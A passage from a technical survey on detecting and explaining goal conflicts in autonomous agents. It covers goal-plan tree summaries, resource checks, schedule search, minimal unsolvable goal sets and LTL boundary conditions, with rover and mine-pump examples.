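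- A goal to record the air temperature is definitely safe. It changes nothing the experiment relies on, and the experiment changes nothing it relies on, so the two can run side by side without further checks.
- A goal to photograph site B definitely clashes, because it includes the effect "location = B" and the experiment has the definite in-condition "location = A".
- A goal to cool the electronics by turning high-power mode off may clash. It does so only if the rover transmits from the site.

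A definite clash like this one is interference, so the agent can keep both goals as long as the rover doesn't leave A too early. To prevent this, the program keeps a set of guarded conditions, which are those an active goal currently relies on. It adds a plan's in-conditions when the plan starts and removes them when the plan ends. It adds a preparatory effect when a step brings it about and removes it when the step that needed it begins. If a plan's effects would contradict a guarded condition, the program suspends that plan's goal until the condition is no longer guarded.

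For the experiment at A and the photograph at B, this works as follows:

1. The rover reaches A. The analysis needs it there, so the program guards "location = A".
2. The photograph goal is ready to move the rover to B. This contradicts the guarded condition, so the program suspends the goal.
3. The analysis starts. "Location = A" is no longer a preparatory effect, but it is now an in-condition, so it stays in the guarded set.
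4. The analysis ends. The program releases "location = A" and guards "results stored", which the transmission needs.
5. The program resumes the photograph goal, and the rover drives to B. If the camera used the same memory as the soil results, the photograph would have to wait until the transmission had begun.

### Deadlock and look-ahead

Checking only the next step of each plan for conflicts can leave the agent stuck. Suppose plan 1 has to keep x true while it runs, and later makes y false. Plan 2 has to keep y true while it runs, and later makes x false. The first steps of both plans are harmless, so the agent starts both and guards x and y. When plan 1 reaches the step that makes y false, the agent suspends it until plan 2 has finished. But the agent also suspends plan 2 at the step that makes x false, until plan 1 has finished, so neither plan ever finishes.

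The program therefore has to look ahead before it starts plan 2, which the summaries let it do. "Not x" is among plan 2's definite effects and x is in the guarded set, so the program delays plan 2 until plan 1 is done. Waiting doesn't help if plan 1 makes y false and the agent has no way to restore it. If the reverse order fails too, the agent can't achieve both goals.

Look-ahead causes some unnecessary waiting because a summary records that plan 2 will make x false but not when. If plan 2 makes x false only in its last step, long after plan 1 would have ended, the agent could safely have started both.

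The designer must choose whether the agent handles potential clashes cautiously or optimistically. A cautious agent treats every potential clash as definite, so the rover would put off cooling its electronics even if it was going to transmit from the lander. An optimistic agent holds a plan back only for definite clashes. It gets more done in parallel, but the rover may turn high power off just when the only workable transmission plan needs it. The program updates the summaries as the agent runs, which makes the choice matter less. Once the rover has committed to one way of transmitting, "high power on" either becomes definite or disappears from the summary. Caution makes more sense when a failed plan does permanent damage, and optimism when the agent can try again.

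Thangarajah and colleagues describe the data structures and algorithms in their 2003 paper but postpone the empirical test, so the evidence on how well the method works comes from later papers.

### Adding up resources

Similar summaries work for fuel, energy and communication channels. Shaw's *Reasoning about Goal-Plan Trees in Autonomous Agents* (2010) describes a version that Thangarajah and others published in 2002. It distinguishes necessary resources, which the agent uses whichever plans it picks, from potential ones, which only some plans use. It also distinguishes reusable resources, such as a radio that two goals can use in turn, from consumable ones, such as fuel. If two goals together need more fuel than the rover has, rescheduling can't resolve the conflict.

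Shaw, Farwer and Bordini's program stores the lowest and highest amount of a resource that each part of the tree could use. For example, an experiment might take 10 units of energy to move to A, 5 for the analysis, and either 12 to transmit from the site or 8 to drive to the lander and transmit from there. The experiment needs between 23 and 27 units. Two such experiments need between 46 and 54, so a rover with 50 units can complete both only if it uses the lander for at least one of them. Wherever there is a choice, the program picks the plan that uses the least. It keeps a running total for all the goals the agent has committed to, and adopts a new goal only if the new total still fits the supply. The running total also reveals shortages that comparing goals two at a time would miss.

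Fixed resource estimates are often unrealistic, because the fuel a rover needs, for example, depends on where it starts. In Winikoff's framework, the programmer can attach a function that looks up the rover's current location and computes the fuel from the distance. If resources run short, the program suspends only as many goals as it needs to, and resumes them if more resources become available.

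Shaw reports that Thangarajah and Padgham tested the resource checks in 2004 by adding them to JACK, a BDI platform. The extended version achieved more goals than plain JACK and took about half a second longer to compute. Shaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 30 goals that drew on five resources, comparing their agent with one that started every goal at once. They repeated each set-up 50 times. When resources were scarce or moderate, the checking agent achieved 36–96% more goals in about the same time. It completed every goal it started, while the other agent spread its resources over many goals and ran out before finishing most of them. When resources were plentiful, both agents achieved every goal.

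They then gave the agents 20 goals and added checks for interference and shared steps to the resource checks. This time the agent without checks failed even with plentiful resources, because its plans overwrote values that other plans needed. The checking agent also saved resources by letting one plan serve several goals, which allowed it to achieve all 20 with a moderate supply that would normally have been too small. The comparison favours the checking agent, since the other agent did no reasoning. It shows that some checking is far better than none, but not which kind is best.

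### The objection about size

None of the D and P sets described above can contain more conditions than the tree mentions, so their total size is at most the number of nodes times the number of conditions, multiplied by a small constant for the different kinds of set. Shaw and colleagues therefore overstate the problem for these sets when they warn that the amount of summary information could grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The tree itself does grow exponentially as a programmer adds levels to it. In *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (2007), Clement, Durfee and Barrett argue that summaries save space, often containing exponentially less information than a full listing, because they leave out which choices lead to which conditions and when each condition matters. Those omissions also cause the agent to wait unnecessarily at times.

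Finding a schedule is hard however the program stores the tree. Shaw and colleagues prove that deciding whether any schedule achieves all the top-level goals within the available resources is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed schedule quickly, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a goal-plan tree. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, a list of three options such as "a or b or not c", contains at least one true option. Each clause becomes a subgoal, and each option becomes a plan for it. The plans for "a" and "not a" need the same single unit of a resource, so the agent can't use both, and a schedule exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

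Shaw and Bordini tried two alternatives to summaries. The first, from 2007, was to translate the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places and a transition can fire only when the places leading into it hold the right tokens. The net can protect a condition directly by blocking any transition that would change it too soon. Shaw and colleagues therefore no longer needed summaries to check for interference, but they found that they still needed them for resources. They also built their nets by hand. Winikoff criticizes the translation for making results hard to trace back to the original goals, which matters to an operator who wants to know why the rover is waiting.

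*An Alternative Approach for Reasoning about the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw and Bordini, 2010) uses constraint logic programming, in which a programmer states rules and a solver looks for an arrangement that satisfies them. The program identifies each pair of plans in which one supplies a condition the other needs, and forbids any plan that would destroy the condition from running between them. Before the agent acts, the program also merges plans that have the same effect and removes goals that the agent lacks the resources to achieve. The solver produces a partial order, which specifies the sequence of plans only where it matters.

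Shaw and Bordini report that the constraint version could handle more goals than the Petri net and did well on trees with many branches. According to Shaw's thesis, however, the Petri net reduced the number of plans by more where goals could share steps.

### Searching through possible schedules

Another approach is to simulate many possible schedules and see which ones work. Yao, Logan and Thangarajah used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples possible continuations at random and puts more effort into the promising ones. (The tree in its name is a tree of schedules, not a goal-plan tree.) Each node is a partial schedule, together with the state of the world that would result from it. The program repeats four steps:

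1. Pick a partial schedule to extend, favouring those that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
2. Add a node for every step that could come next.
3. From one of the new nodes, carry on with random permissible steps until every goal is achieved or nothing more can run, and count the goals achieved. Do this several times and keep the best count.
4. Pass that count back up to the earlier nodes.

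When its search budget runs out, the program returns the best next step it has found. In each of 50 trials with 20 goal-plan trees, it achieved all 20 goals. Using summaries had also achieved all 20 goals on similar trees, so Yao and colleagues concluded only that the search was no worse than using summaries.

The difference was clearer when the search could switch between goals in the middle of a plan. *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) describes a rover with two plans of two actions each. The first plan, a rock experiment, collects a sample, which the rover can do only at the right location, and then analyses it, which overwrites the data buffer. The second uploads an image by compressing the picture in the buffer and then transmitting it, which requires the rover to reorient itself and lose the position it needs for sampling. If the rover finishes the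 experiment first, it loses the image, and if it finishes the upload first, it can no longer collect the sample. Neither order works if the scheduler treats each plan as a single block. But the rover can achieve both goals if it collects the sample, compresses the image, analyses the sample and then transmits the image.

Yao and Logan compared this action-by-action search against summaries and two simple rules. Under the first rule, the agent finishes each goal before starting the next. The other rule is round robin, in which the agent alternates between goals. It is the default in Jason, a widely used BDI platform. The table gives the average number of goals achieved out of 10, over 50 sets of goals. The first three rows are for randomly generated trees, and the last is for a lift controller in a ten-storey building.

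| Test | One goal at a time | Round robin | Summaries | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans per goal, a third of plans depend on earlier steps | 10 | 3.04 | 10 | 10 |
| Two plans per goal, all subplans depend on earlier steps | 10 | 2.82 | 9.72 | 10 |
| As above, but longer plans and usually only one per goal | 6.52 | 1.32 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Lift controller | 10 | 1.10 | 10 | 10 |

Round robin does badly because it constantly lets one goal undo another's preparations. Summaries do far better, but they achieve fewer goals as the trees get harder, and they make some goals wait much longer than others. In the second row, the variance in completion time was 373 with summaries and 19 with tree search, compared with 1,856 when goals were run one at a time. Yao and Logan explain that an agent using summaries runs goals almost one after another while it protects preparatory effects.

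The random trees contained no in-conditions, so these tests covered only part of what Thangarajah's method protects. The lift could hold any number of passengers, which removed a common source of conflict. Even so, the search had a large advantage in the hardest case. It was also fast, planning 150 actions for ten goals in 35 milliseconds.

The agent can reuse that schedule until it takes on a new goal or the world changes unexpectedly, and then it has to search again. In tests where the surroundings changed at random about twice per decision, tree search still achieved between 8.7 and 9.1 goals out of 10, compared with at most 3.3 for finishing one goal at a time.

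Tree search provides less explanation than summaries do. It returns a next step, and a conflict appears only as a lower count in the simulations that ran into it. A program that uses summaries can report that it has suspended the photograph because the soil analysis needs the rover at A. To get the same message from tree search, a programmer would have to add code that examines the failed simulations and identifies which condition blocked which step.

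The 2024 system from Yao, Alechina and Logan keeps the search but drops the goal-plan tree. Their agent can have goals such as "travel to A without exceeding a gradient of 5%", which combine a result to achieve with a condition to maintain. Goal-plan trees can't express a condition on the whole run, and listing every order in which an agent could achieve the parts of such a goal would take an exponentially large tree. The system instead tracks each goal's progress with a small state machine. It accepts both plans written by people and policies that a program has learned by trial and error.

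Yao and colleagues tested it on a simulated rover in a 21 × 21 grid with ten holes. The rover had to carry out between 8 and 15 soil experiments, return to base and recharge once, without falling into a hole or running out of battery. None of its plans took the holes into account, so the scheduler had to avoid them. Over 50 runs, the rover completed every experiment when it had 11 or fewer, and averaged 14.5 when it had 15. Each decision took about 50 milliseconds with 15 goals. With that many experiments and only one recharge, some of the random maps may have had no complete solution, so the average doesn't show whether the shortfall came from weak scheduling or from goals that couldn't all be achieved together.

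Goal-plan trees are still used for other purposes. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes them as a standard abstraction of a wide range of BDI platforms and uses them to explain an agent's behaviour.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

All these methods depend on the conditions the programmer supplies. If the programmer forgets to record that analysing a rock sample overwrites the data buffer, the effect appears in no summary, so the program never delays the analysis, and a simulated schedule that destroys the image counts as a success. The Petri net and the constraint solver would miss the conflict too. The scores above don't measure this risk, because the agent's description of its actions exactly matched the simulated world in the experiments.

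Listing too many conditions causes the opposite problem. If the programmer marks the camera as unusable whenever the rover is moving, even though it works at low speed, the agent will delay photographs for no reason. This error is easier to tolerate but harder to notice, because nothing fails.

Yao and Logan note that some languages, including GOAL, already require programmers to specify the conditions for each action, while in Jason this is extra work. Yao, de Silva and Logan reduce the work by deriving the conditions of plans and goals from those of the basic actions. A plan's definite pre-conditions are those that its steps need and no earlier step can bring about. For example, a plan to make coffee may require the agent to be in the kitchen already, if none of its steps takes it there. If an action has several possible outcomes, its definite effects are the ones that all the outcomes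 share. The programmer no longer has to keep a plan's conditions consistent with its steps by hand, but a mistake in one action's conditions affects every plan that uses the action.

Detecting interference between learned plans still depends on written conditions. The 2024 scheduler can simulate a learned policy one action at a time, so nobody has to list the policy's steps in advance. But it still needs each action's pre-conditions and effects, and it assumes that an action always has its described effects. A rover whose wheels sometimes slip breaks that assumption, so a schedule that worked in simulation may leave it short of the charging station.

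## Finding the smallest sets of goals that cannot be achieved together

Proving that no schedule can achieve all of an agent's goals takes a search through every possible plan, since failing to find a schedule doesn't prove that none exists. Automated planners can do this search, and researchers have used them to list every smallest set of goals that cannot be achieved together, so that a person can see which goals to give up.

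### More goals than the budget allows

A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state assigns a value to each variable, such as the rover's location. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal is true, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken.

Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, notes that classical planning requires a plan to achieve every goal. If a rover has fifteen experiments to run but fuel for only fourteen, a classical planner reports only that no plan exists. Oversubscription planning handles cases where time or budget does not allow every goal. It limits the plan's total cost and separates hard goals, which every plan must achieve, from soft goals, which are optional.

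The usual aim is to find the plan whose soft goals have the highest total value, which requires someone to assign a value to each goal. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, avoid these values because users often find them hard to specify. Their program works out which soft goals exclude which others, and the user decides what to keep. In one of their examples, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. With 16 units it can deliver all three, so the conflict depends on the fuel budget as well as the goals.

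### Conflicts and corrections

A minimal unsolvable subset (MUS) is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but removing any one of them makes the rest achievable together. The three packages form a MUS. A minimal correction set (MCS) is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable together, when removing only some of them would not be enough. "Minimal" means that no goal in the set is superfluous, so one MCS may contain more goals than another.

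In one of Eifler's test problems, a rover has three soft goals: a soil sample (A), a high-resolution image (B) and a rock sample (C). Its budget is three-quarters of the lowest known cost of achieving all three. The MUSes are {A, B} and {B, C}, so the image conflicts with each sample, but the samples are compatible with each other. Dropping the image removes both conflicts, so {B} is an MCS. If the rover keeps the image, it must drop both samples, so {A, C} is the other MCS. Dropping both A and B also removes the conflicts, but {A, B} is not an MCS because dropping B alone is enough.

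A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if it stops doing so when any member is removed. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use the fact that the MCSes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes. The reasoning is short:

1. A plan that achieves a set of goals also achieves every subset of it.
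2. Any set that contains a MUS is therefore unachievable. Conversely, every unachievable set contains a MUS, which one can find by removing goals for as long as the rest stays unachievable.
3. So after the agent drops a set of goals R, the remaining goals are achievable exactly when they don't contain a whole MUS. That is the case exactly when R includes at least one goal from every MUS.
4. The MCSes are the minimal sets R that do this.

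The goals left after removing an MCS form a largest achievable set. These sets resemble the largest consistent subsets in van Riemsdijk's definition of conflicting goals, but the test here is whether some plan can achieve every goal in the set, taking fuel and time into account.

In a task based on the card game FreeCell, the planner can finish any two of the four suits within its budget but not three, so each of the four sets of three suits is a MUS. Eifler and colleagues note that "only two suits can be finished" would be a better explanation than a list of the four sets, but their program doesn't look for such patterns.

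### Searching through the subsets

The most direct way to find the MUSes is to test one set of goals after another. Eifler's program can start with all the soft goals and ask a planner whether any plan achieves them. If there is none, it tests the sets that are one goal smaller, and it goes no further down wherever the planner finds a plan. For the rover, the search runs as follows:

1. There is no plan for soil, rock and image together.
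2. There is a plan for soil and rock, so each of those is achievable alone too. There is no plan for soil and image, or for rock and image.
3. There is a plan for the image alone. Both of the unachievable pairs are therefore MUSes.

The program can also start from the empty set and add goals as long as a plan exists that achieves them all. This suits tight budgets, where the achievable sets are small, while working downwards suits budgets that allow most of the goals.

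In the worst case, either search has to consider every subset of the goals, and 19 goals have 524,288 subsets. Testing each subset is itself a planning problem. The planner can show that a subset is achievable by finding one plan, but it has to rule out every possible plan to show a conflict, so running out of time before finding a plan is not enough.

The tests repeat much of the same work, because only the goals change from one to the next. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues avoid this repetition in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* by exploring the possible states once. One version of their program builds a compact diagram of every state the agent can reach within its budget, then checks each set of goals against the diagram. Another keeps a list of the largest sets of goals it has reached, and abandons any state from which it can't add to the list. On 1,517 benchmark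 tasks with a tight budget (a quarter of the lowest known cost of achieving every goal), the second version found all the MUSes in 1,189 tasks within half an hour each, compared with 1,026 for the best earlier method. When the budget was three-quarters of that cost, it found them all in only 745 tasks, because a larger budget puts more states within reach.

Even an efficient search may have to report a huge number of sets. If an agent can achieve any nine of its 19 goals together but never ten, every set of ten goals is a MUS, and there are 92,378 such sets. There can also be far more MCSes than MUSes. Ten conflicting pairs with no goals in common give ten MUSes but 1,024 MCSes, because the agent can drop either goal from each pair.

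The numbers in Eifler's benchmarks were usually much smaller. With a budget of half the lowest known cost, lift-control tasks had about 5 MUSes on average and Mars rover tasks about 11. Tasks in the Gripper domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, averaged 228, with a maximum of 792. These averages exclude tasks the program couldn't finish, which may well have had more.

### Goals about the course of a plan

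A planner checks its goals in the final state, but some goals concern what happens along the way, such as delivering package P1 before package P2. Linear temporal logic can express such a goal as a formula, which Eifler, Steinmetz and their co-workers convert into an ordinary goal. Their program first turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine like the ones in Yao's 2024 scheduler. For the two packages, the automaton could start in a "neither delivered" state, move to "satisfied" if P1 arrives first, and move to "violated" if P2 does.

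The program then adds the automaton's current state to the planning task as a variable that is updated after every action. The requirement that the automaton end in an accepting state becomes a condition on the task's final state, so the planner can treat it like any other soft goal. A plan may continue after violating this goal, because it is optional.

In a delivery example from Eifler and colleagues, three goals form a MUS, a smallest set of goals that cannot be achieved together. The goals are to deliver P1 before P2, load P1 only once and keep truck T1 off a certain road. If a user asks why P1 doesn't arrive first, the answer is that P1 would have to be loaded twice or T1 would have to take that road. Goals like these, which constrain how a plan is carried out, make the analysis harder. On mid-sized tasks, Eifler and colleagues found that it remained reasonably effective for up to four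 or five such goals, and sometimes for more.

### Answering "why not this goal?"

Once the program has the MUSes and MCSes, it can answer questions about a plan by looking up the answers in these sets. Suppose the rover's current plan collects both samples but doesn't take the image. The table shows how the method that Fouilhé and colleagues describe would answer four questions.

| Question | What the program looks up | Answer |
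|---|---|---|
| Why is there no image? | MUSes that contain the image and otherwise only goals the plan achieves | It conflicts with the soil sample and also with the rock sample |
| Can the rover take the image as well? | The same MUSes | No |
| What if it has to take the image? | The same MUSes | It can no longer collect either sample |
| How can it take the image? | MCSes that don't contain the image, leaving out goals the plan already misses | Give up both samples |

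If the program finds no MUS for the first question, the user can have the extra goal without giving up any other. If the user insists on a set of goals that no plan achieves, the MUSes within that set identify the conflicts, and dropping all the goals in any one of its MCSes makes the rest achievable together. Fouilhé and colleagues collected these types of question by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Eifler's original method handled only "why not?" questions.

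The same question can have different answers for different plans. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a delivery task with eleven goals and ten MUSes. Suppose a user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid the road between the café and the packing station. Avoiding it conflicts with using one truck for packages 0 and 2 and, in a separate MUS, with delivering package 4 to the post office. In a third MUS, avoiding the road conflicts with the combination of delivering package 3 and using one truck for packages 2 and 3. The program mentions only conflicts with goals that the current plan achieves, so it leaves out the conflict with package 4 if the plan doesn't deliver that package to the post office.

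In Fouilhé's running example, a parent wants to go shopping (S), cook dinner (C) and take the children to a sports match (M). Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the only MUS is {C, M} and the MCSes are {C} and {M}. The paper prints the MUS as two separate sets, {C} and {M}, which is a mistake because the parent can do either one alone. Shopping is in no MUS, so giving it up would not resolve the conflict. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to cancel the match.

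### Testing the explanations on people

Eifler and Hoffmann tried their tool on six planning researchers, three with explanations and three without. The group was too small to show whether the explanations had an effect, but the trial exposed a gap in the tool, which could answer questions only about an existing plan. Almost all six researchers began by choosing goals that no plan could achieve together, so they had no plan to ask about.

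Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, ran a much larger study with paid participants recruited online. It used three planning tasks: a parent's afternoon of errands and lifts (25 MUSes), package delivery with limited fuel (37), and a Mars rover with limited power and fixed times for sending data (102). For each task, they collected 50 runs by people who could ask about conflicts and 50 by people who couldn't. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. Participants had up to half an hour to choose goals, check whether a plan existed, and try again.

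People with explanations scored higher on average in all three tasks. The difference was statistically significant throughout the task about a parent's afternoon and from the fifteenth minute of the delivery task. It was not significant in the rover task, where the group without explanations had caught up by the end. Participants who had used the tool before did better on the rover task than newcomers, so part of the difficulty may have been learning how to use the tool's answers.

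The comparison probably makes the explanations look somewhat more effective than they are. Eifler and colleagues excluded anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question, but they couldn't apply the same filter to the other group, who had no way of asking questions. They may therefore have removed more of the less engaged people from the explanation group than from the other.

Fouilhé's 2026 study gave all 131 participants explanations and tested whether a conversation works better than fixed wording. Sixty-five participants picked from a list of questions and got answers built from templates. The other 66 could type questions in their own words or click on suggested ones, and a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) turned these into formal queries and put the results into plain English. The researchers had computed all the conflicts beforehand, because this takes too long for a live conversation,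 so the model did not have to search for them.

In the main task, participants planned a family's day with 19 possible activities, 224 MUSes and 313 MCSes. They had 15 minutes to score as many of the 27 possible points as they could. The language-model group averaged 20.8 and the template group 20.5, which is not a significant difference. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second found the best combination. The language-model group rated their interface significantly higher for helpfulness.

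In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversation helps those who use it. But more motivated participants may both ask more questions and try harder at the task.

The researchers checked 100 of the typed or clicked questions by hand, and the language model identified both the type of question and the goals involved in 91. Most of the errors were harmless, such as an unnecessary request for clarification. The researchers did not measure whether the model's plain-English summaries of the conflicts were accurate, which is a serious omission because a summary that drops one goal from a MUS of three presents two compatible goals as conflicting. They also switched off the component that translates new goals into logic, so that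 everyone would work on the same task. The study therefore does not show how well people can add goals in their own words.

### What the sets leave open

A MUS does not rank its goals, so {C, M} gives a parent no reason to prefer the match to dinner. A goal that appears in many MUSes may still be worth keeping. Starting from the most valuable goals, a common strategy in the 2022 study, can also miss the best solution. In the family's day, the best solution drops six activities, including drinks with friends, which had the highest value of any activity (3 points).

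If every goal has a positive value and the values add up, a program can find the best choice by totalling the values of the goals in each MCS and dropping the goals in the one with the lowest total. With 313 MCSes, this takes almost no time. The participants' task was hard only because the software didn't have the point values, which stood in for preferences that real users have but haven't written down.

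A MUS also doesn't include the reason its goals conflict. Some participants in the 2022 study wanted to know more about how the task worked, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann explain a conflict by looking for the smallest relaxation of a time or resource limit that would remove it, such as extending a deadline by an hour. This relaxation can matter more to a user than the MUS itself, since a deadline may be easier to change than a goal.

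Another approach is to find where every possible plan fails. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) describes a rover that has to collect two samples on a grid and return to base. Sarwar and Ray's program identifies the squares that any successful route must cross and reports the first one the rover can't reach on its battery.

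All of these answers depend on the planner's model of the world, which can be wrong in the same ways as a scheduler's written conditions. The user's model may also differ from the planner's. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fire chief who wants to send out both small and big engines, unaware that deploying the small ones rules out the big ones. The system searches for the smallest set of facts that would show the chief why the plan fails. It assumes that the planner's model is correct and that the chief's needs fixing. If the planner's rule about the engines is out of date, the explanation could persuade the chief to reject a plan that would have worked.

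## Finding the circumstances in which compatible goals clash

A planner that looks for minimal unsolvable subsets of goals works from one initial state and one budget. The mine pump controller's goals are to run the pump when the water is high and to keep it off when there is methane. On a dry day with clean air, the planner would find no conflict between these goals. An engineer needs to know the circumstances in which they do conflict before the controller goes into service.

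Let h stand for high water, m for methane and p for the pump being on. In linear temporal logic (LTL), where □ means "always", ◇ "eventually" and ○ "at the next step", the goals are:

> No flooding: □(h → ○p)
>
> No explosion: □(m → ○¬p)

Most versions of the example add a domain property, which is a fact about the mine and not something the controller tries to achieve:

> Pump effect: □((p ∧ ○p) → ○○¬h)

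If the pump runs for two steps in a row, the water is no longer high at the step after that. A satisfiability checker is a program that tests whether any sequence of states makes a set of formulas true, and it finds that one does for these three formulas.

### The three conditions

Van Lamsweerde and his co-workers introduced boundary conditions to describe when goals diverge. In the definition that later papers use, a formula B is a boundary condition for a set of goals if:

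1. B, the domain properties and all the goals together are contradictory.
2. Dropping any one goal makes the remaining goals consistent with B and the domain properties.
3. B is not equivalent to the negation of the goals, which would only mean "at least one goal fails".

The formula ◇(h ∧ m), "at some point there is high water and methane together", passes all three tests:

1. One step after the two coincide, the flooding goal requires the pump to be on and the explosion goal requires it to be off.
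2. Without the explosion goal, the controller can turn the pump on and the water can go down. Without the flooding goal, it can leave the pump off. Neither choice breaks the pump-effect property.
3. Suppose the water rises in clean air and the controller leaves the pump off. The flooding goal fails, although high water and methane never coincide, so the formula doesn't just mean "at least one goal fails".

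The formula h ∧ m, which describes only the first step, also passes. Engineers usually prefer ◇(h ∧ m) because it is more general, being true whenever h ∧ m is and in other cases too.

### Patterns and tableaux

The earliest method was to match the goals to a known pattern and look up its boundary condition. Van Lamsweerde's group worked out three such patterns of diverging goals, which Degiovanni and colleagues reproduce in their 2016 paper. In the "Achieve-Avoid" pattern, one goal is to achieve Q eventually whenever P is true, another is to avoid S for good once R is true, and Q always involves S. The boundary condition is ◇(P ∧ R). For example, a rover might have one goal to drill after every request for a sample and another never to draw high power again once its battery is damaged. Drilling draws high power, so the goals clash if a request arrives when the battery is damaged.

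Formulas from the patterns are short and readable, but each pattern gives only one, and goals that fit no pattern get none. The 2016 method handles more kinds of goal. It takes the domain properties and goals as LTL formulas and builds a tableau, a graph of all the ways to make them true together:

1. The program splits each formula into what it requires now and what it requires from the next step on. For example, □φ becomes "φ now, and □φ from the next step", and ◇φ becomes a choice between "φ now" and "◇φ from the next step".
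2. It deletes states that contain a contradiction, and states from which a promised "eventually" can never come true.
3. It looks for steps that lead out of the remaining graph, and for paths that stay inside it but never fulfil an "eventually". It turns these into candidate formulas.
4. A satisfiability checker tests each candidate against the definition.

The program found at least one boundary condition in each of nine test cases, taking at most 12 seconds. Some of the formulas are very hard to read. The one for the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system contains 42 variables or negated variables, joined by 58 logical operators. The method also misses some conditions, because every formula it produces contains a temporal operator. For example, if one goal is for p to be true at every step after the first and another is for p to be false at some point, the goals clash whenever p is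 true at the start. The boundary condition is p, which the program can't produce because it has no temporal operator.

More seriously, the paper's own illustration produces a formula that is the negation of the goals in different words. Its tableau for the mine pump leaves out the one-step delay in the goals and yields ◇((¬h ∧ m ∧ p) ∨ (h ∧ (m ∨ ¬p))). Without the delay, this formula is true exactly when at least one of the two goals fails. The third condition should rule it out, but the program checks that condition by comparing how the formulas are written, not what they mean.

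### Searching by trial and error

Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018), in *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification*, accept goals of any form in LTL. Their program starts with every part of the goals and domain properties, along with the negation of each part. It makes new formulas by joining two old ones, by replacing part of one with part of another, or by changing a single symbol. It could reach ◇(h ∧ m) in three moves:

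1. Join h and m to get h ∧ m.
2. Put this in place of "h → ○p" in the flooding goal to get □(h ∧ m).
3. Change □ to ◇.

The program gives each formula one point if it contradicts the goals and domain properties, and up to one more for the second condition, divided equally among the goals. It adds half a point if the formula is not the negation of the goals, and a small bonus for being short. A boundary condition therefore scores just over 2.5. The program keeps the highest-scoring formulas for the next round and stops after 50 rounds.

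The researchers ran the program ten times on each of 16 case studies and found at least one boundary condition in every case, though not in every run. All ten runs on the mine pump succeeded, and they took two seconds on average to find a first condition. Only three of the ten runs on the ambulance system succeeded. In the slowest case, a protocol for sharing a resource, one run took more than nine hours to find its best formula. But the tableau program failed to finish that case and five other large ones within three hours.

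*Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) approaches the same task with local search, which improves a candidate through a series of small changes.

The genetic algorithm often finds too many boundary conditions. One run on the mine pump produced 53, and one on the ambulance system produced 129. Keeping only the most general ones reduced these to 9 and 8, but 9 is still a lot for a pump with two goals.

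### Removing duplicates

Many of the remaining formulas describe the same conflict. One of those for the mine pump is:

> ◇(h ∧ ¬m ∧ p ∧ ○((¬h ∧ ¬p) ∨ (h ∧ (m ∨ ¬p))))

This formula is true when, at some point, the water is high, there is no methane and the pump is on, and the next step matches one of five combinations of water, methane and pump states. In four of these, the pump is off, which violates the flooding goal whether or not there is methane. The two goals clash only in the fifth, where the water is still high and methane has appeared. Neither this formula nor ◇(h ∧ m) implies the other, so a filter that keeps the most general formulas keeps both.

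Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter filter in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* They take one boundary condition, exclude the circumstances that another describes, and check whether what is left is still a boundary condition. A formula f is a "witness" of B if B ∧ ¬f is not a boundary condition. Excluding the short formula means that high water and methane never coincide, which leaves only three of the long formula's five cases. The pump is off in all three, which contradicts the flooding goal by itself. Dropping the explosion goal therefore doesn't restore consistency, so what is left fails the second condition in the definition of a boundary condition. This makes the short formula a witness of the long one. The long formula is not a witness of the short one, so the program keeps the short one.

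In Luo and colleagues' tests, the genetic algorithm found an average of 40.7 boundary conditions for the mine pump. Keeping only the most general ones reduced this to 4.5, while the new filter reduced it to 1.4. They also built a version that filters during the search. Whenever it finds a boundary condition, it adds that condition's negation to the domain properties, so the search can't return to the same circumstances. This reduced the average time for the mine pump from 146 seconds to 61.

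The timings and success rates reported for these methods are hard to reproduce, so only very large differences in speed between them are meaningful. Luo and colleagues ran the 2018 program with its 2018 settings, and it failed in all ten runs on six of the 16 cases that the earlier paper had reported as solved. When another group reran their own faster version a year later, the mine pump case took 1,318 seconds instead of 61.

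### Building conditions from the goals

That group, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, showed that there is no need to search at all. Their first program, SyntacBC, writes the negation of the goals as "the first goal fails or the second goal fails" and replaces one half with a narrower statement. For the mine pump, this can give:

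> ◇(h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ (m ∧ ○p)

Either high water is at some point followed by the pump being off, or there is methane at the first step and the pump is on at the second. The formula contradicts the goals and is narrower than their negation, so it meets the first and third conditions automatically. The program only has to check that the narrower half is consistent with the domain properties and the other goals. This takes a few thousandths of a second.

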